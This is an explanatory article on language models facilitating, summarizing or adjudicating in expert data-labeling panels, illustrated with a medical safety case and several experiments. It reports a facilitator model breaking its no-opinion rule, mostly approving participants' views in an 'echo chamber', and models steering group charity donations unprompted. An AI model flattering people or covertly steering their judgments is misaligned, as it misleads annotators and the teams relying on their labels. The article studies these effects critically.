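# Language models as facilitators, summarizers and members of expert labeling panels

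## What does an expert labeling panel do, and where can a language model enter it?

Data labeling, or annotation, means attaching judgments to pieces of data so that developers can use them to train or test a computer system. Some labels are simple, such as the name of an animal in a photograph. Others require professional knowledge, as when radiologists mark tumors on scans or physicians decide whether a chatbot's medical advice could hurt someone. Professionals disagree about such judgments, so developers often ask several of them to label the same items. A group of experts who do this is called an expert labeling panel.

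The panel starts with several labels for each item and usually has to reduce them to one. Since 2023, researchers have tried using large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, at various points in that process.

### The path of one item

In a hypothetical case, a 70-year-old man tells a chatbot that he takes lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug, and asks whether he can use ibuprofen for a sore back. The chatbot answers that a normal dose with food is fine for a few days. Three physicians, each working alone, have to label this answer "safe" or "unsafe" using a page of written guidelines. The family doctor and the emergency physician choose "safe". The nephrologist, a kidney specialist, chooses "unsafe" because taking ibuprofen with lisinopril can injure the kidneys of someone who also takes a diuretic or already has kidney disease, and the chatbot asked about neither.

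Software compares the three physicians' labels and flags any disagreement. Unanimous items usually go straight into the dataset, so nobody rechecks items on which all three made the same mistake.

The number of flagged items depends on the task, the number of raters and the number of labels. The closest real counterpart to the invented case is HealthBench, a dataset in which physicians judged whether chatbot answers to health questions met given criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analyzed 60,896 of these judgments by 186 physicians. Each case typically had only two physicians, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the 29,511 cases. In *Understanding Expert Disagreement in Medical Data Analysis through Structured Adjudication*, Schaekermann, Beaton and colleagues (2019) had 36 sleep technologists, in twelve panels of three, assign 30-second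 windows of overnight recordings to one of five sleep stages. Panel members disagreed on 44% of the 10,349 windows.

A flagged item can go to deliberation, where the raters exchange reasons and may change their labels, or to adjudication, where someone chooses or writes one final label. The sleep study used a strict form of deliberation. One expert at a time went through the panel's disputed windows and saw the colleagues' current labels and earlier written reasons. The expert then relabeled each window and had to cite at least one rule from the scoring guidelines. Colleagues appeared only under pseudonyms because, in a face-to-face trial, the most dominant or most respected members had sometimes swayed the others. After every expert had made one pass, 37% of the disputed windows were still in dispute.

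Suppose the majority prevails in the ibuprofen case and the panel labels the answer "safe". This becomes the reference label, which everyone who uses the dataset treats as correct. If developers train a filter on the dataset to block dangerous advice, it learns to let similar answers through. If they use the dataset to test a filter instead, one that blocks this answer loses a point even if the nephrologist was right.

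### Why there is often no answer key

Nobody can look up whether the nephrologist was right. As Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) remark in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, a team that had the true value for every item would not need to annotate. Teams instead rely on "gold" labels, which experts often write for a sample of the items, and "silver" labels, which are the majority's choice. An expert panel is the usual source of gold labels, so there is rarely a higher standard to check it against. Some fields do have an outside check, as when a biopsy confirms what a radiologist saw on a scan. The ibuprofen answer has no such check, because even if the man took the pills and felt fine, the advice could still be wrong for many others who ask the same question.

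Without an answer key, a two-to-one split doesn't show which side erred, or whether anyone did. Researchers classify the possible causes in several ways. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications, interviewed ten people from annotation teams and identified five causes: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the annotator's identity. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups causes by whether they lie in the data, the task or the annotator. To decide what to do with a split, it is enough to distinguish mistakes, unclear guidelines and real differences of judgment.

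Perhaps the family doctor skipped the word "lisinopril". That is a mistake, and correcting it loses nothing.

Or perhaps the guidelines don't specify whether "safe" means safe for a typical patient or for anyone who might plausibly send that message. Each of the three labels is then correct under one of these readings. Deleting the dissenting label hides the ambiguity, which will cause disagreement again a few items later. The remedy is to rewrite the guidelines and label again. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) counts both unclear guidelines and mistakes as "noise", which is fair in that a team should want to eliminate both. But here the disagreement comes from the guidelines rather than a physician's mistake.

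The last possibility is that all three physicians interpret the words the same way but disagree about how much kidney risk is acceptable for a few days of comfort. Their split then reflects disagreement among competent physicians about the answer, and a dataset that records only "safe" misrepresents medical opinion.

*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites an analysis of two datasets of human preferences between chatbot answers. More than 30% of the examples contained disagreement, and pure error explained fewer than a quarter of those cases. Medical safety is less a matter of taste than these preferences are, so error could well explain a larger share of the disagreements among physicians.

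HealthBench offers more direct evidence, which suggests that a few bad graders explain little of the disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas found that the physician's identity accounted for 2.4% of the variance in labels. Removing the votes of seven outlying physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points. Missing information mattered more. When a separate group of physicians had marked a question as short on context or ambiguously phrased, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times those for questions without uncertainty. When the medicine itself was uncertain, the odds were almost unchanged (an odds ratio of 1.01). The ibuprofen question, which doesn't mention kidneys or diuretics, would count as short on context, and a team could fix it by adding the missing facts. Yet this kind of uncertainty explained only about 3% of the variance in disagreement. Some 82% of the variance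 in labels was specific to the particular case, and this remainder includes both one-off slips and real differences of judgment.

Teams can clarify the guidelines first and see what disagreement remains. In *Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026), annotators worked through about 50 pilot samples and the researchers revised the guidelines before five people labeled each item independently. All five then chose different labels in only about 1% of cases, which the paper takes as a sign that the guidelines were no longer causing the disagreement. This is weak evidence, because five people guessing at random among five labels would all differ only about 4% of the time, and an unclear rule tends to split people into just two groups.

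### Settling a split without a model

The oldest methods, called independent aggregation, need no contact between the raters. A majority vote makes the ibuprofen answer "safe", two to one. Weighted statistical aggregation, as in the model Dawid and Skene published in 1979, uses the whole dataset to estimate how reliable each rater is on each label, and could let the nephrologist's label outweigh the other two. Other methods call for further human review. A senior adjudicator can read the item and decide, or the three physicians can discuss it until they agree or give up. A team can also keep the whole distribution instead of choosing one label, recording the answer as two-thirds "safe" and one-third "unsafe".

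Two surveys show how common these methods are in research on human language. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2023) examined 591 publications that introduced text datasets. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) audited 2,667 annotation tasks from papers of 2018 to 2025. Both surveys mix expert panels with crowdworkers and other annotators.

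| Way of settling | Klie and colleagues: papers where adjudication applied | Kunilovskaya and colleagues: all annotation tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 34% | 12.6% |
| Weighted or probabilistic aggregation | 1% | 0.2% |
| Expert or additional annotator decides | 14% | 3.4% |
| Discussion to consensus | no separate count | 4.8% |
| Whole distribution kept | no separate count | 0.5% |
| Other or mixed | 2% | 2.4% |
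| None described, or unclear | 46% | 76.1% |

The columns differ largely because their denominators differ. The audit's 76.1% includes tasks with a single annotator per item or with simple averaging, where there was nothing to adjudicate. Among the 637 tasks that do describe a method, majority vote accounts for 53% and discussion for 20%. The smallest shares are rough because a language model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, extracted the audit's data and matched the human-adjudicated coding on this field only about 80% of the time. Still, in both surveys, majority vote is by far the most common method, and many papers do not report how the final labels were decided.

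### The four roles of a model

A language model can serve in this process as a facilitator, summarizer, panel member or adjudicator. People held all of these roles before, and some of what can go wrong is already known from their work.

A facilitator guides the discussion and does not vote. In a video-conference trial for the sleep study, a human moderator kept the experts on topic. A model in this role receives the item, the guidelines and the experts' labels and comments so far, and outputs questions. One question to the family doctor might be whether poor kidney function would change the label. The experts see the question alongside their colleagues' comments. They see no label from the model, although a question about kidneys already suggests a particular label.

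The summarizer restates the panel's positions or drafts the text on which the panel votes. A person does this job in a Delphi study, a consensus method in which experts rate statements anonymously over several rounds and see summaries in between. In the classic form, as Schaekermann and colleagues describe it, that person also discards comments that seem irrelevant. A model summarizer can also leave comments out. It condenses the full set of labels and reasons into a paragraph, which the experts see beside the original comments or in place of them. If the paragraph omits the kidney argument and the originals are hidden, two of the three physicians may never see that argument.

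A language model can join the panel as an additional voting member. It gets the same item and guidelines as the physicians, preferably without their labels, and returns a label, often with a reason. If it chooses "unsafe", the split becomes two to two. Software can add the model's vote after the physicians have finished, so they may never see it. If they see the model's label before choosing their own, they give assisted labels, which are open to anchoring, the pull of a value seen beforehand. The extra vote also adds less when the model and the experts make correlated errors, meaning they tend to be wrong on the same items.

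When the experts disagree, a model adjudicator receives the item, the guidelines, the three labels and any written reasons, and it outputs the final label, usually with a justification. Some designs send this label back to the physicians for approval, while others use it without showing it to them.

Researchers can combine the roles, for instance by having one model both ask the questions and write the summary. Most experiments on these roles used models released between 2023 and 2025. Later models are much stronger at many tasks, so each result applies only to the model tested.

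### How to measure whether the model helped

The most direct way to evaluate a panel is to measure its accuracy against an independent reference, meaning one that comes from neither the panel nor the model. Where no such reference exists, researchers often compare the panel with other experts, which measures how closely it agrees with them.

Inter-rater agreement, which is how often raters give the same label, needs no reference at all, and this makes it popular. Raw agreement flatters a panel when one label is common, because two physicians who call nearly everything "safe" will agree most of the time whatever they read. Cohen's kappa corrects for this in the case of two raters. With p_o for the observed share of agreement and p_e for the share to expect by chance, the formula is

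κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so that 1 stands for perfect agreement and 0 for no more than chance.

Suppose two of the physicians label the same 100 chatbot answers, and an outside check, which is rarely available, shows that 20 of the answers are unsafe. At first, each physician marks 20 answers "unsafe", 15 of them correctly, and the two agree on 82 of the 100. By chance, both would say "unsafe" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4% of cases and "safe" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64%, so p_e is 0.68 and kappa is (0.82 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.44. One physician then persuades the other that a missing kidney warning does not make an answer unsafe, and both relabel everything. Each now marks only 10 answers "unsafe", 8 of them correctly.

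| | Before the discussion | After the discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose "unsafe" | 11 | 9 |
| Only one chooses "unsafe" | 18 | 2 |
| Both choose "safe" | 71 | 89 |
| Observed agreement | 0.82 | 0.98 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Kappa | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| Accuracy of each physician | 90% | 86% |
| Unsafe answers each physician catches, out of 20 | 15 | 8 |

Kappa has doubled while both physicians have become worse at the task. The pair has moved from "moderate" to "almost perfect" agreement on the widely cited Landis and Koch scale. Klie and colleagues call such boundaries arbitrary and warn that high agreement does not guarantee good labels. A model whose questions, summaries or votes reach every member of a panel can also raise agreement while making the members worse at labeling, so a rise in agreement alone is poor evidence that the model helped.

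A panel's workload can be measured in expert minutes per item, added up over its members, so three physicians who spend two minutes each use six expert minutes. In the sleep study, the researchers estimated three hours of work per expert for one round of labeling and one of review, or roughly 38 seconds of expert time per window across the three panel members. A model that shortens the discussion saves some of this time, unless the experts spend the saved time reading its output.

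Confidence is how sure the experts say they are of their labels. Schaekermann and colleagues asked their technologists whether the adjudicated result deserved more trust than their own initial labels. Such answers bear on whether experts will tolerate a procedure, but the physician who changed position on kidney warnings might also report more confidence than before.

Finally, one can count how many minority labels remain in the published data. Klie and colleagues recommend releasing each annotator's raw labels together with the adjudicated ones. The record for the ibuprofen answer would then contain two labels of "safe", one of "unsafe" and, ideally, the nephrologist's reason, which a later team could use to reopen the case.

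## Does it help when the model questions annotators or leads their discussion?

A facilitator neither votes nor writes the final label, so it has less formal power over the result than a model in any other role. It can still change what annotators think about. Some facilitator models question each annotator in private, and the annotators never meet. Others join a group chat and try to draw out what each member knows. In four online experiments published in 2025 and 2026, participants generally welcomed such a model, but there is much less evidence that it improved their decisions. None of the participants took part as domain experts.

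### What the model may ask and say

A facilitator model is usually an ordinary chat model with a prompt, written instructions it receives before the conversation. In *Wisdom of the Crowd, Without the Crowd*, Khadar, Runningen and colleagues (2025) published the full prompt of a model that questions annotators one at a time. They call it Socratic because it tests a belief by questioning the person who holds it. The model receives the text, background on the task, and the annotator's label and stated confidence. The annotator defends the label, and the model asks about gaps between that defense and the text. If it finds a contradiction, it asks the annotator to revise the claim and starts again. If the reasoning holds up, it encourages the annotator to label the item again.

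Most of the other rules restrict the model. It must leave the choice to the annotator and not draw its own conclusions about the data. It may ask only one question at a time, in messages of at most three sentences. It also must not provide outside information. If an annotator requests some, the model gives a stock refusal and asks what they already know. The researchers added this rule because the model's training data might contain the answer, which the model could then reveal.

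The model always opens by asking why the annotator chose the label and which parts of the text mattered. It can then look for counter-evidence. One participant thought a product review was straightforward criticism. The model asked whether any part could be read as sarcastic, and the participant found one and changed the label. Other questions test the boundary between two labels. One participant called a review sarcastic because of its title, "Love at First Sip? Not". The model asked whether the plainer title "Didn't Like This At All" would have changed that, and the participant said it would. Dataset builders can learn from such answers which words the label depends on.

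The Socratic prompt might not let a model ask the family doctor in the ibuprofen case about poor kidney function. Under the prompt, the model may raise counter-examples but should minimize outside information, and neither the man nor the chatbot mentioned kidneys. On medical items, a rule that stops the model from giving away the answer may also stop it from asking the most useful question.

In a group chat, designers also have to decide when the model speaks and to whom. In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) had their software query GPT-4o every 90 seconds during a ten-minute discussion, and whenever a participant tagged it. Each time, the model received the transcript, the participants' names and the time remaining. They instructed it to make sure everyone shared what they knew and to keep track of pros and cons. It had no information about the options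 beyond what participants typed, so it couldn't give away the answer.

Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, tried a more selective design. They gave one of their facilitators a list of ways conversations fail, such as drifting off topic, with a matching response for each. This facilitator stepped in most often because people were agreeing too early or without giving reasons.

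### Questioning annotators in private

Khadar and colleagues recruited 133 people in the United States through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies. Each participant labeled one text for each of two tasks. In the sarcasm task, they decided whether an Amazon product review was sarcastic. The researchers used the 40 reviews on which earlier annotators had disagreed most, and there was no answer key because sarcasm has no formal definition. In the relation task, participants decided whether a sentence expresses that a person lived or died in a certain place. For example, an annotator had to decide whether a sentence reporting that Litvinenko died of polonium poisoning "in his home in London" expresses that he lived there. This task has official guidelines, and the researchers could check the answers for 21 of the 40 sentences.

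Participants first labeled both texts alone and rated their confidence. They then discussed each label with Claude 3 Haiku, a small model from 2024, and had to send it at least two messages. Afterwards they could keep the label, switch or choose "not sure".

Participants switched from one label to the other 24% of the time in the relation task and 6% of the time in the sarcasm task. Only 71 of the relation labels have a known answer. They got 38 of these (53.5%) right before the discussion and 46 (64.8%) afterwards.

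The net gain of eight labels came entirely from sentences that, under the guidelines, didn't express the relation. Participants had often seen the relation in them at first. Correct labels on these sentences rose from 20 to 29 out of 45, while those on sentences that did express the relation fell from 18 to 17 out of 26. Someone who had answered "not expressed" every time would have scored 63.4%, almost the same as the participants after their discussions.

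In some conversations, the model pushed people toward "not expressed" by insisting that a sentence must state the relation outright, although an implied relation also counts. Some participants changed their labels as a result, and one thanked the model for the clarification. The model also broke its main rule at least once by telling a participant that "not expressed" would be the more accurate label. A bias toward "not expressed" raises accuracy on this set of sentences, but it would lower accuracy on a set where most sentences do express the relation.

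Khadar and colleagues describe these errors as rare and report that the model more often corrected misunderstandings of the task. Those corrections could well explain most of the gain. But we can't tell from the accuracy figures alone whether annotators read the guidelines better or generally shifted toward the more common answer.

Confidence rose much more than accuracy. Participants were "very sure" of 57.5% of their 266 labels before the discussion and 85.3% after it. About 28% of the labels moved from "somewhat sure" to "very sure". (The paper's introduction reports this as a share of participants, but the results count labels.) The 266 include sarcasm labels, which can't be marked right or wrong. Still, 35% of the relation labels with a known answer were wrong after the discussion, so at least some of the added confidence was probably misplaced.

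The conversations may explain why people became so sure. The model restated the participant's argument in almost every message, usually at greater length and in better order, and its most common type of message approved the participant's label. One participant felt more confident because the model had understood their reasoning, and took this as a sign that other people would too. But another called the exchange an "echo chamber", and a third said it was easy to "steam roll the AI".

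### Was it better than talking to other people?

Khadar and colleagues compare their 64.8% with 48.9% for annotators who had discussed the same sentences with each other. The second figure comes from data collected years earlier for *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement* (Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues, 2018), so annotators were not randomly assigned to the model or to live discussion.

In the 2018 experiment, 316 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, another platform for paid online tasks, went through four stages that started an hour apart. They first labeled ten texts alone. Software then formed groups of three with one dissenter on each disputed text. The groups discussed these texts in two rounds of chat, without a moderator, and each member privately chose a final label or marked the case "irresolvable". In the last stage, they saw what the others had decided. Groups that began two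 to one settled on the majority's label about half the time and otherwise ended in some other way, including staying split.

The two experiments differ in platform, pay, workload, year and which texts people discussed. In 2025, every participant discussed both texts with the model, whereas in 2018, groups discussed only disputed texts. The 2018 labels in the comparison include some that nobody discussed, which dilutes any effect discussion had.

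Sentences that don't express the relation also make up more of the checked labels in the 2018 data (74%) than in the 2025 data (63%), and both sets of annotators found these sentences harder at the start. The table gives accuracy by sentence type, calculated from the error rates Khadar and colleagues report.

| Relation task | Model, before | Model, after | Live discussion, before | Live discussion, after |
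|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checked labels | 71 | 71 | 1,003 | 1,003 |
| Overall accuracy | 53.5% | 64.8% | 47.2% | 48.9% |
| Correct when the sentence expresses the relation | 69% | 65% | 91% | 94% |
| Correct when it doesn't | 44% | 64% | 32% | 33% |
| Average of the two rows above | 57% | 65% | 61% | 64% |

Weighting both types of sentence equally shrinks the gap after discussion from 16 percentage points to less than two. Accuracy still improves more with the model, by about 8 points compared with 2 for live discussion. The model may therefore have improved labels more often than live discussion did, but the headline comparison greatly exaggerates how much more accurate its annotators were.

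In the sarcasm task, people's confidence rose significantly more with the model than in the 2018 data. They switched 6% of their labels with the model and 11% in the 2018 data, but this difference was not statistically significant. Without an answer key, there is no way to compare accuracy or tell which switches were improvements.

The 2025 experiment had no group that simply looked at the sentences again, so people might have corrected themselves without the model's questions. In the 2018 experiment, Schaekermann and colleagues had 24 workers reconsider their labels alone and another 26 reconsider after seeing how their group had voted, without a discussion. Neither group improved detectably on the original labels. Workers who discussed the cases did improve, measured by F1, a score that falls when a worker misses relations or sees relations that aren't there. This makes it more plausible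 that the model's questions did something that a second look would not. However, with so few people in the two groups that didn't discuss the cases, a modest benefit from rereading could have gone unnoticed.

The model's clearest advantage is that an annotator can talk to it at any hour without waiting for other people. In 2018, the researchers had to discard 110 of 418 groups because too many members, or the lone dissenter, had dropped out.

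Socratic questioning by a model doesn't obviously save working time. Participants in 2025 spent an average of 15.4 minutes labeling and discussing two texts, or 7.7 minutes per text. The 2018 workers spent about an hour on at least ten texts, or about six minutes or less per text. At 7.7 minutes each, three physicians would spend 23 minutes in total on a single item, compared with less than one minute in the sleep study. A panel would have time for Socratic questioning only on a small number of disputed items.

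### More facts, same choice

A model in a group chat can pass one member's knowledge to the others, which private questioning can't do. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied how groups share knowledge with a task called a hidden profile. Each member receives only some of the facts about several options, chosen so that everyone's facts favor the wrong option. The group can find the best option only by pooling their facts. Groups often fail because people tend to repeat facts that everyone already has and to mention facts that support their own first preference.

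Alsobay and colleagues used this task in a randomized experiment with 1,475 people, again from Prolific. The 281 groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member saw 14 or 15 of the 30 facts about the cities. If each good fact adds a point and each bad fact subtracts one, the full set gives Eldoron 6 points and Myloria 2, but each member's own facts gave Myloria 3 points and Eldoron only 1 or 2.

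About 70 groups had no facilitator. A similar number saw a single message at the start that encouraged everyone to share what they knew. A sixth participant facilitated some of the other groups, and GPT-4o facilitated the rest. The human and the model received the same core instructions, and neither saw any facts about the cities. The preregistered main outcome was the number of different facts that came up.

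| Condition | Facts mentioned, compared with no facilitator | All five members shared a fact | Mentioned facts favored Eldoron | Group chose Eldoron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No facilitator | – | 39% of groups | 60% | 31% |
| One-time message | +1.3 (not significant) | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | +0.4 (not significant) | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| GPT-4o | +2.9 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

Groups with the model mentioned about three more facts than groups without a facilitator, and significantly more than groups in either of the other conditions. The increase seems to have come from the quietest members. With the model, the least active person in a group contributed more new facts than in unfacilitated groups, while the most active person contributed about as many. The model addressed someone by name in 68% of its messages. Human facilitators did so in 25% of theirs, perhaps because they found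 it awkward to single people out. These facilitators were ordinary participants with a page of instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how the model would compare with a professional.

None of this helped groups choose the right city. The differences in the last column of the table are small enough to be chance. A rough calculation from the published percentages puts the model's true effect, compared with no facilitator, anywhere from 23 percentage points worse to 6 points better, so a large benefit is unlikely but a small one is possible.

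The groups' main problem was how they used the facts. If each group with the model had simply added up the good and bad points it mentioned, 63% would have chosen Eldoron, but only 23% did. Alsobay and colleagues estimate that a point for or against Myloria moved a group's choice almost twice as much as a point for or against Eldoron. All five members had started with facts that favored Myloria, and this may have continued to affect how they judged new facts. Collecting more facts may also have left less time to weigh them.

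An expert labeling panel could easily have the same problem. Suppose a facilitator gets the nephrologist to explain the kidney risk. The other two physicians may dismiss the explanation as a rare exception. To prevent this, the model would also have to help the panel weigh the new fact, for instance by asking each physician to reconsider the label assuming the man takes a diuretic. Some researchers go further and have the model argue against the majority, which makes it much less neutral.

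### People can like a facilitator that doesn't help

Parisi and colleagues studied agreement rather than correctness in two experiments with real money. Groups of three Prolific participants divided a donation budget among charities. In each of three rounds, each member proposed a split alone, discussed it with the group in a five-minute text chat and then gave a final individual split. Nine charities shared $7,200, and groups that agreed more closely had more influence on how the money was divided.

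The smaller experiment, with 204 people, compared Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 mini as facilitators. Every round had one of these models, so the experiment can't show whether a facilitator is better than none. The larger experiment, with 675 people in 225 groups, allows that comparison because each group had one round without a facilitator, one in which Gemini summarized the discussion and one in which Gemini used the list of conversational failures described above.

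Neither style of facilitation significantly increased agreement, but there was hardly any room for an increase. On a scale from 0 to 100, half of all groups scored 100 after their discussion, and three-quarters scored above 96. The participants had a financial reason to agree, they all saw the same information, and few had a strong stake in the outcome. Expert panels disagree far more, so this result is only weak evidence about whether facilitation would help them agree.

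At the end of the larger experiment, significantly more participants preferred discussion with a model as facilitator than without one. Many explained that the model had made the conversation more inclusive. But the ratings they gave right after each round show no such benefit. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average rating for how far they "felt heard" was 4.5 without a model and 4.4 with one. Messages were also no more evenly distributed among group members when a model was present, and people wrote slightly fewer of them. Parisi and colleagues call this an "illusion of inclusion".

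More equal participation would not necessarily have led to better decisions. In the 2018 experiment on live discussion, groups whose members wrote similar amounts were less likely to settle a case, and when they did settle one, they were less likely to be right. This is only a correlation, and in the more successful groups, one member with a good argument may have done most of the writing. Either way, balanced participation isn't a reliable sign of accurate labels.

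The facilitator also affected where the money went. With the model that looked for conversational failures, participants gave the Global Fund for Women a share 5.5 percentage points smaller than in rounds without a facilitator. With the summarizing model, the share was 3.8 points smaller. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and they examined nine charities under two styles of facilitation, so some differences would appear by chance. These two were large enough (p < 0.001) to remain significant after a standard correction for that many comparisons, but a replication would still be worthwhile.

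Nobody had instructed the model to favor any charity. Based on the transcripts, Parisi and colleagues suspect that it steered groups by repeating members' proposals. When one member suggested an unusual split, the model restated it neatly, and the others then anchored on that number. A facilitator that keeps returning to one physician's argument could steer a labeling panel in the same way, without ever stating a label. Agreement scores would not reveal this influence, because groups can agree just as closely on a different answer. The model has even more influence when it drafts the text that everyone is supposed to accept.

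Satisfaction was a poor guide to results in the other experiments too. Participants in the Socratic experiment expected discussion to help with 48% of their labels and afterwards judged that it had helped with 68%, but their accuracy improved much less clearly. In the hidden-profile experiment, people rated GPT-4o as better than the human facilitators at drawing out and combining information, but also as more distracting. GPT-4o did draw out more information, but its groups did not make better choices.

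### Would it work with experts?

These experiments don't show how physicians or other specialists would respond to a facilitator model, but there is some reason to expect a larger benefit. Specialists differ in what they know, as the members of a hidden-profile group do, and Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitation may help more when expertise is unevenly spread. Experts may also gain more from exchanging reasons. When the workers in the 2018 experiment thought that a case required more expertise, their groups were less likely to settle on the correct label. Discussion can't supply knowledge that nobody in the group has, but specialists would bring knowledge of their field to it.

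However, the Socratic model seems to have helped mostly with a definition that participants had misapplied. An experienced panel with well-tested guidelines should make fewer such mistakes. Questioning changed few labels in the sarcasm task, where the definition is open to interpretation. Schaekermann and colleagues likewise found that groups were less likely to settle a case when members blamed their disagreement on a vague definition, contradictory evidence or personal taste. If the three physicians disagree about how much kidney risk is acceptable, a model's questions probably won't change their labels, but they could prompt the physicians to write down a reason for each one.

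Private questioning also prevents a dominant colleague from swaying the other experts. But the whole panel then talks to the same model. If it misstates a guideline, as Claude 3 Haiku did, three physicians may separately make the same mistake, and the item will look like unanimous agreement. Newer models probably misread guidelines less often. Experts may also notice an error sooner than online participants, at least when they know the guidelines well.

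A direct test would need items whose labels can be checked independently, such as scans with biopsy results. Researchers could randomly assign experts to reread the disputed items alone, answer a model's questions about them or discuss them with colleagues. They should report accuracy separately for scans with and without a tumor. Otherwise, a model that nudges everyone toward "no tumor" could appear to improve the panel because most scans don't show one.

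## What happens when the model summarizes the disagreement or drafts the consensus text?

A facilitator that only restates one member's proposal may still pull the whole group toward it, as seems to have happened when groups divided money among charities. A summarizer has more influence because panel members respond to its wording, sometimes without seeing one another's. Researchers have tried models as summarizers with specialists in RNA medicines, pairs of people sorting text into categories, and thousands of British citizens. Only the RNA study used an expert panel, and none could check its results against an independent answer.

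### What the model decides at each step

Suppose the three physicians in the ibuprofen case each write a reason for their label. The family doctor, who chose "safe", writes that a few days of ibuprofen at a normal dose rarely harm anyone. The emergency physician also chose "safe", but assumed that the man's kidneys are healthy. The nephrologist chose "unsafe" because the chatbot should have asked about kidney disease and diuretics. Software collects the labels and reasons and passes them to a model, which has to write a text that all three might accept.

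The model first has to decide which physicians share a position. If it groups them by label, the nephrologist dissents alone from the other two. But the emergency physician and the nephrologist both make the answer depend on the man's kidneys, so grouping by reasons puts the nephrologist in the majority.

Next, the model writes a draft, choosing what to leave out and how to word the rest. An obvious compromise would be "Short-term ibuprofen is generally safe, with caution in people who have kidney problems." All three physicians could endorse this sentence, but it doesn't settle the label, because the chatbot's answer contained no such caution. The family doctor could read the sentence as support for "safe" and the nephrologist as support for "unsafe".

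The draft then goes back to the panel, with or without the original comments. If the nephrologist objects, the model revises the text and determines how much it changes. It could add a mention of people who take diuretics, which makes the sentence more specific, or change "generally" to "often", which makes it vaguer. Either change might win the nephrologist's vote.

Finally, the panel votes only on texts that the model has written, so a rule such as "unsafe unless the chatbot first asks about kidney disease" can't win if the model never drafts it.

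The end product of a Delphi study is the agreed text. A labeling panel can use such a text as a new guideline or as the published reason for a label, but it must still label the item, and it can't rewrite the chatbot's answer to make the choice easier. In some studies, the model also gives its own opinion, as in a clinician trial with a model-written synthesis and Delphi studies where the model answers the questions. This makes it hard to separate the effect of the summary from the effect of the opinion.

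### Rewriting statements for an expert panel

For *A Controlled Comparison of Human and AI-Assisted Automated Revision of Delphi Statements*, Nello, Tedone and colleagues (2026) recruited 50 clinicians, researchers and patient representatives for a Delphi study on RNA-based medicines, which include the messenger RNA vaccines against COVID-19. They randomly split the panelists into two groups of 25. Both groups used a five-point scale to rate the same 28 statements about the development, quality and regulation of these medicines. A statement passed if at least 75% of the raters agreed or strongly agreed with it. Statements that failed went through one revision and a second vote.

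For one group, human reviewers read the panelists' comments, went back to the literature and rewrote the failed statements. For the other, software did most of this in stages. One component searched the comments for references that panelists wanted to add, and another summarized the supporting documents. A third received the statement, the level of agreement, the comments and relevant passages from the documents. It wrote a new version and a log that gave the reason for each change and linked it to a comment or source. Two researchers who had helped develop the statements, but did not vote, checked the references, summaries and new text before the panel saw them. The study therefore compares human revision with revision by a model under human supervision. The article doesn't name the language model.

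Panelists knew the study included both kinds of revision but not which kind their own group received, so neither distrust of AI nor enthusiasm for it is likely to explain the results.

| | Human revision | AI-assisted revision |
|---|---|---|
| Statements that passed before revision | 20 of 28 (71%) | 13 of 28 (46%) |
| Statements that needed revision | 8 | 15 |
| Additional statements that passed afterwards | 6 (75% of those revised) | 11 (73% of those revised) |
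| Statements that passed in the end | 26 of 28 (93%) | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The pass rate rose by 39 percentage points with AI-assisted revision and by 21 points with human revision. The AI-assisted gain was larger because more statements had failed in that group, and almost the same share of failed statements passed after revision in both groups. These results don't support Nello and colleagues' conclusion that the software fixed a greater proportion of failed statements. With only 8 revised statements in one group and 15 in the other, a rough calculation allows for a true difference in that proportion of more than 35 percentage points in either direction.

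The two groups also differed by 25 percentage points before any revisions, compared with 7 points at the end. The makeup of a panel can therefore matter more than the gap the study set out to measure. Neither group voted again on unchanged statements, so the revisions may not explain all of the added support. Some panelists may have become more favorable on a second reading, and a statement that narrowly fails one vote will sometimes pass the next by chance. In the AI-assisted group, support for a statement on safety monitoring rose from 7 of 16 raters to 12 of 16, exactly the 75% needed to pass.

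A higher pass rate could also mean either that the statements became clearer or that they merely became harder to object to. The researchers report that the model's drafts needed very little editing. In three of the four cases that did, the reviewer deleted a sentence that began with "However". Such sentences often contain a qualification or an objection. If these did, the human reviewer, not the model, removed the dissent, which may have made the statements easier to accept.

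Better wording can clear up misunderstandings, but some statements in both groups still failed after rewording. Most of these concerned contentious or speculative questions with little evidence, on which the panelists held different views.

Nello and colleagues write in their abstract that AI assistance accelerated revision and substantially reduced manual work, but they later acknowledge that they recorded neither turnaround time nor the reviewers' workload. The reviewers may well have saved time, since they checked drafts instead of writing them. But panelists in both groups had the same two weeks to respond, so faster rewriting would shorten only part of the process.

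### Suggesting shared codes

Qualitative researchers also have to turn several people's labels into one. They invent short descriptions, called codes, for passages of text instead of choosing from a fixed list. Two coders rarely use the same words, so they have to work out which differences matter and agree on a shared set of codes.

*CollabCoder* (Gao, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is a tool that guides two coders through this process with help from GPT-3.5. Each coder first works alone and can pick from the model's suggestions. The tool then shows both coders' codes side by side, with the keywords they marked as evidence and how certain they were. It also scores how similar the two codes are in meaning, from 0 to 1. If the coders can't agree on the wording, the model proposes three versions based on the passage and both coders' input.

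The tool counts any score above 0.8 as agreement. In an example from the article, one coder describes a book review as "Excellent guide for new college students" and the other as "Excellent read for aspiring business students". The two descriptions score 0.876, so the tool counts them as agreement even though they name different audiences. In a study of who reads business books, that difference would be worth discussing.

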